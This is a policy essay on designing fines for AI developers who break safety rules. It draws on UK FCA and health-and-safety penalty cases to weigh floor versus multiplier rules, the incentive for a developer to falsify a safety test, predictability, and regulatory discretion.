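British regulators already punish poor reporting separately from the problem the report should have revealed. The FCA's *Decision Procedure and Penalties Manual* (2026) has a separate section on penalties for late and incomplete submissions. In 2026 the FCA also fined the engineering company Wood Group about £13 million for misleading investors, not for managing a project badly. The FCA's *John Wood Group plc* (2026) describes one project on which the company counted $22.9 million of cost savings without detailed plans for achieving them,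 and left out another $20 million of likely costs.

The FCA also chose a base that suited this kind of violation. Mishcon de Reya's *FCA fines John Wood Group plc for misleading financial reporting* explains that the FCA used the average value of the company's shares instead of revenue, since false accounts mainly hurt shareholders. The FCA started with 0.375 per cent of that value, or £4.125 million. For a false safety test, the base could be what a real test would have cost, which would tie the fine to what the developer saved.

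No fine can deter a company from lying if it would lose all its assets by telling the truth. Suppose investigators have discovered B's violation, and the floor rule puts B in the highest tier. If B tells the truth, it will lose all of its $50 million. A false test result that moved it to the lowest tier would reduce its fine to $5 million, and if the regulator discovered the lie, B would still lose only $50 million. Once a violation has been discovered, the regulator should therefore have someone other than the company test the model.

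### Complexity

A combined rule can bring two sets of experts to court, one arguing over which training runs to count and the other over the chance of a catastrophe. The measure of size can also change after the regulator has set the fine. The FCA fined Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, £1.8 million, based partly on his income. Farrer & Co's *Enforcement and litigation update* reports that a tribunal cut this to £1.1 million because Barclays had since cancelled his right to some deferred shares, which reduced the income used in the calculation.

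The floor rule avoids some of these disputes because often only one of its two amounts matters. The court would not need to know exactly what B spent on training. For A, it would need to know only whether the violation belonged in the highest tier. Under the multiplier rule, the court would always need to know both the training cost and the tier.

### Unpredictability

Courts can disagree about a fine even when they agree on the risk. In the Whirlpool case, a contractor died after a factory conveyor knocked over the platform he was working on. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal both assessed the offence as low culpability and harm category 3, for which the table's starting point is £35,000.

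The appeal judges raised this to about £250,000 because of the death, and then to £500,000 because of the company's turnover of about £700 million. They deducted £50,000 for mitigating factors and a third for the guilty plea, leaving £300,000. The trial judge had started at £1.2 million and reached £700,000.

A single rating can also determine most of the penalty. The British Safety Council describes a case against the brewer Carlsberg in which the disputed rating for likelihood of harm changed the starting point for the fine by more than £1 million. The court chose the more serious category and fined Carlsberg £3 million.

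Such variation makes it harder for a company to decide whether to settle or appeal, and similar companies may pay very different amounts. It does not necessarily weaken deterrence, since a risk-neutral company considers only the average fine. Fines in AI cases would probably vary more at first, because there would be no earlier decisions to compare them with.

### Regulatory discretion

The FCA's formula leaves the regulator a lot of freedom over the size of a fine. According to Financial Reporter's *Listed company fined £13m by FCA over misleading statements*, Wood Group's fine was £18.6 million before the settlement discount, four and a half times the £4.125 million that the formula gave at the second step. Lewis Silkin's *FCA fines John Wood Group plc for issuing misleading statements* (2026) notes that the aggravating and mitigating factors lowered the fine overall, so the increase must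 have come from the deterrence step.

The law firm Ashurst argues in *A View From The Exchange* (2024) that the FCA routinely ignores its own framework and should abandon it. Before 2010, regulators set these penalties by looking at all the circumstances of a case. They adopted the five steps after a tribunal became uneasy about the lack of guidelines. The FCA's *Changes to our penalty and decision-making policies* (2026) proposes changing how the agency calculates fines for individuals but leaves the formula for firms unchanged.

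Ashurst's criticism is fair, but the Monzo case shows why a regulator might need this freedom. Following the formula strictly would have produced a trivial fine for a breach that was serious and hard to detect, as Developer B's violation is. However, the FCA listed eight considerations for adding £10 million without explaining why it did not add £5 million or £20 million. An AI law could allow such additions but require the regulator to publish its estimates of the probability of detection and of how much the developer saved. A developer could then challenge those estimates in court.
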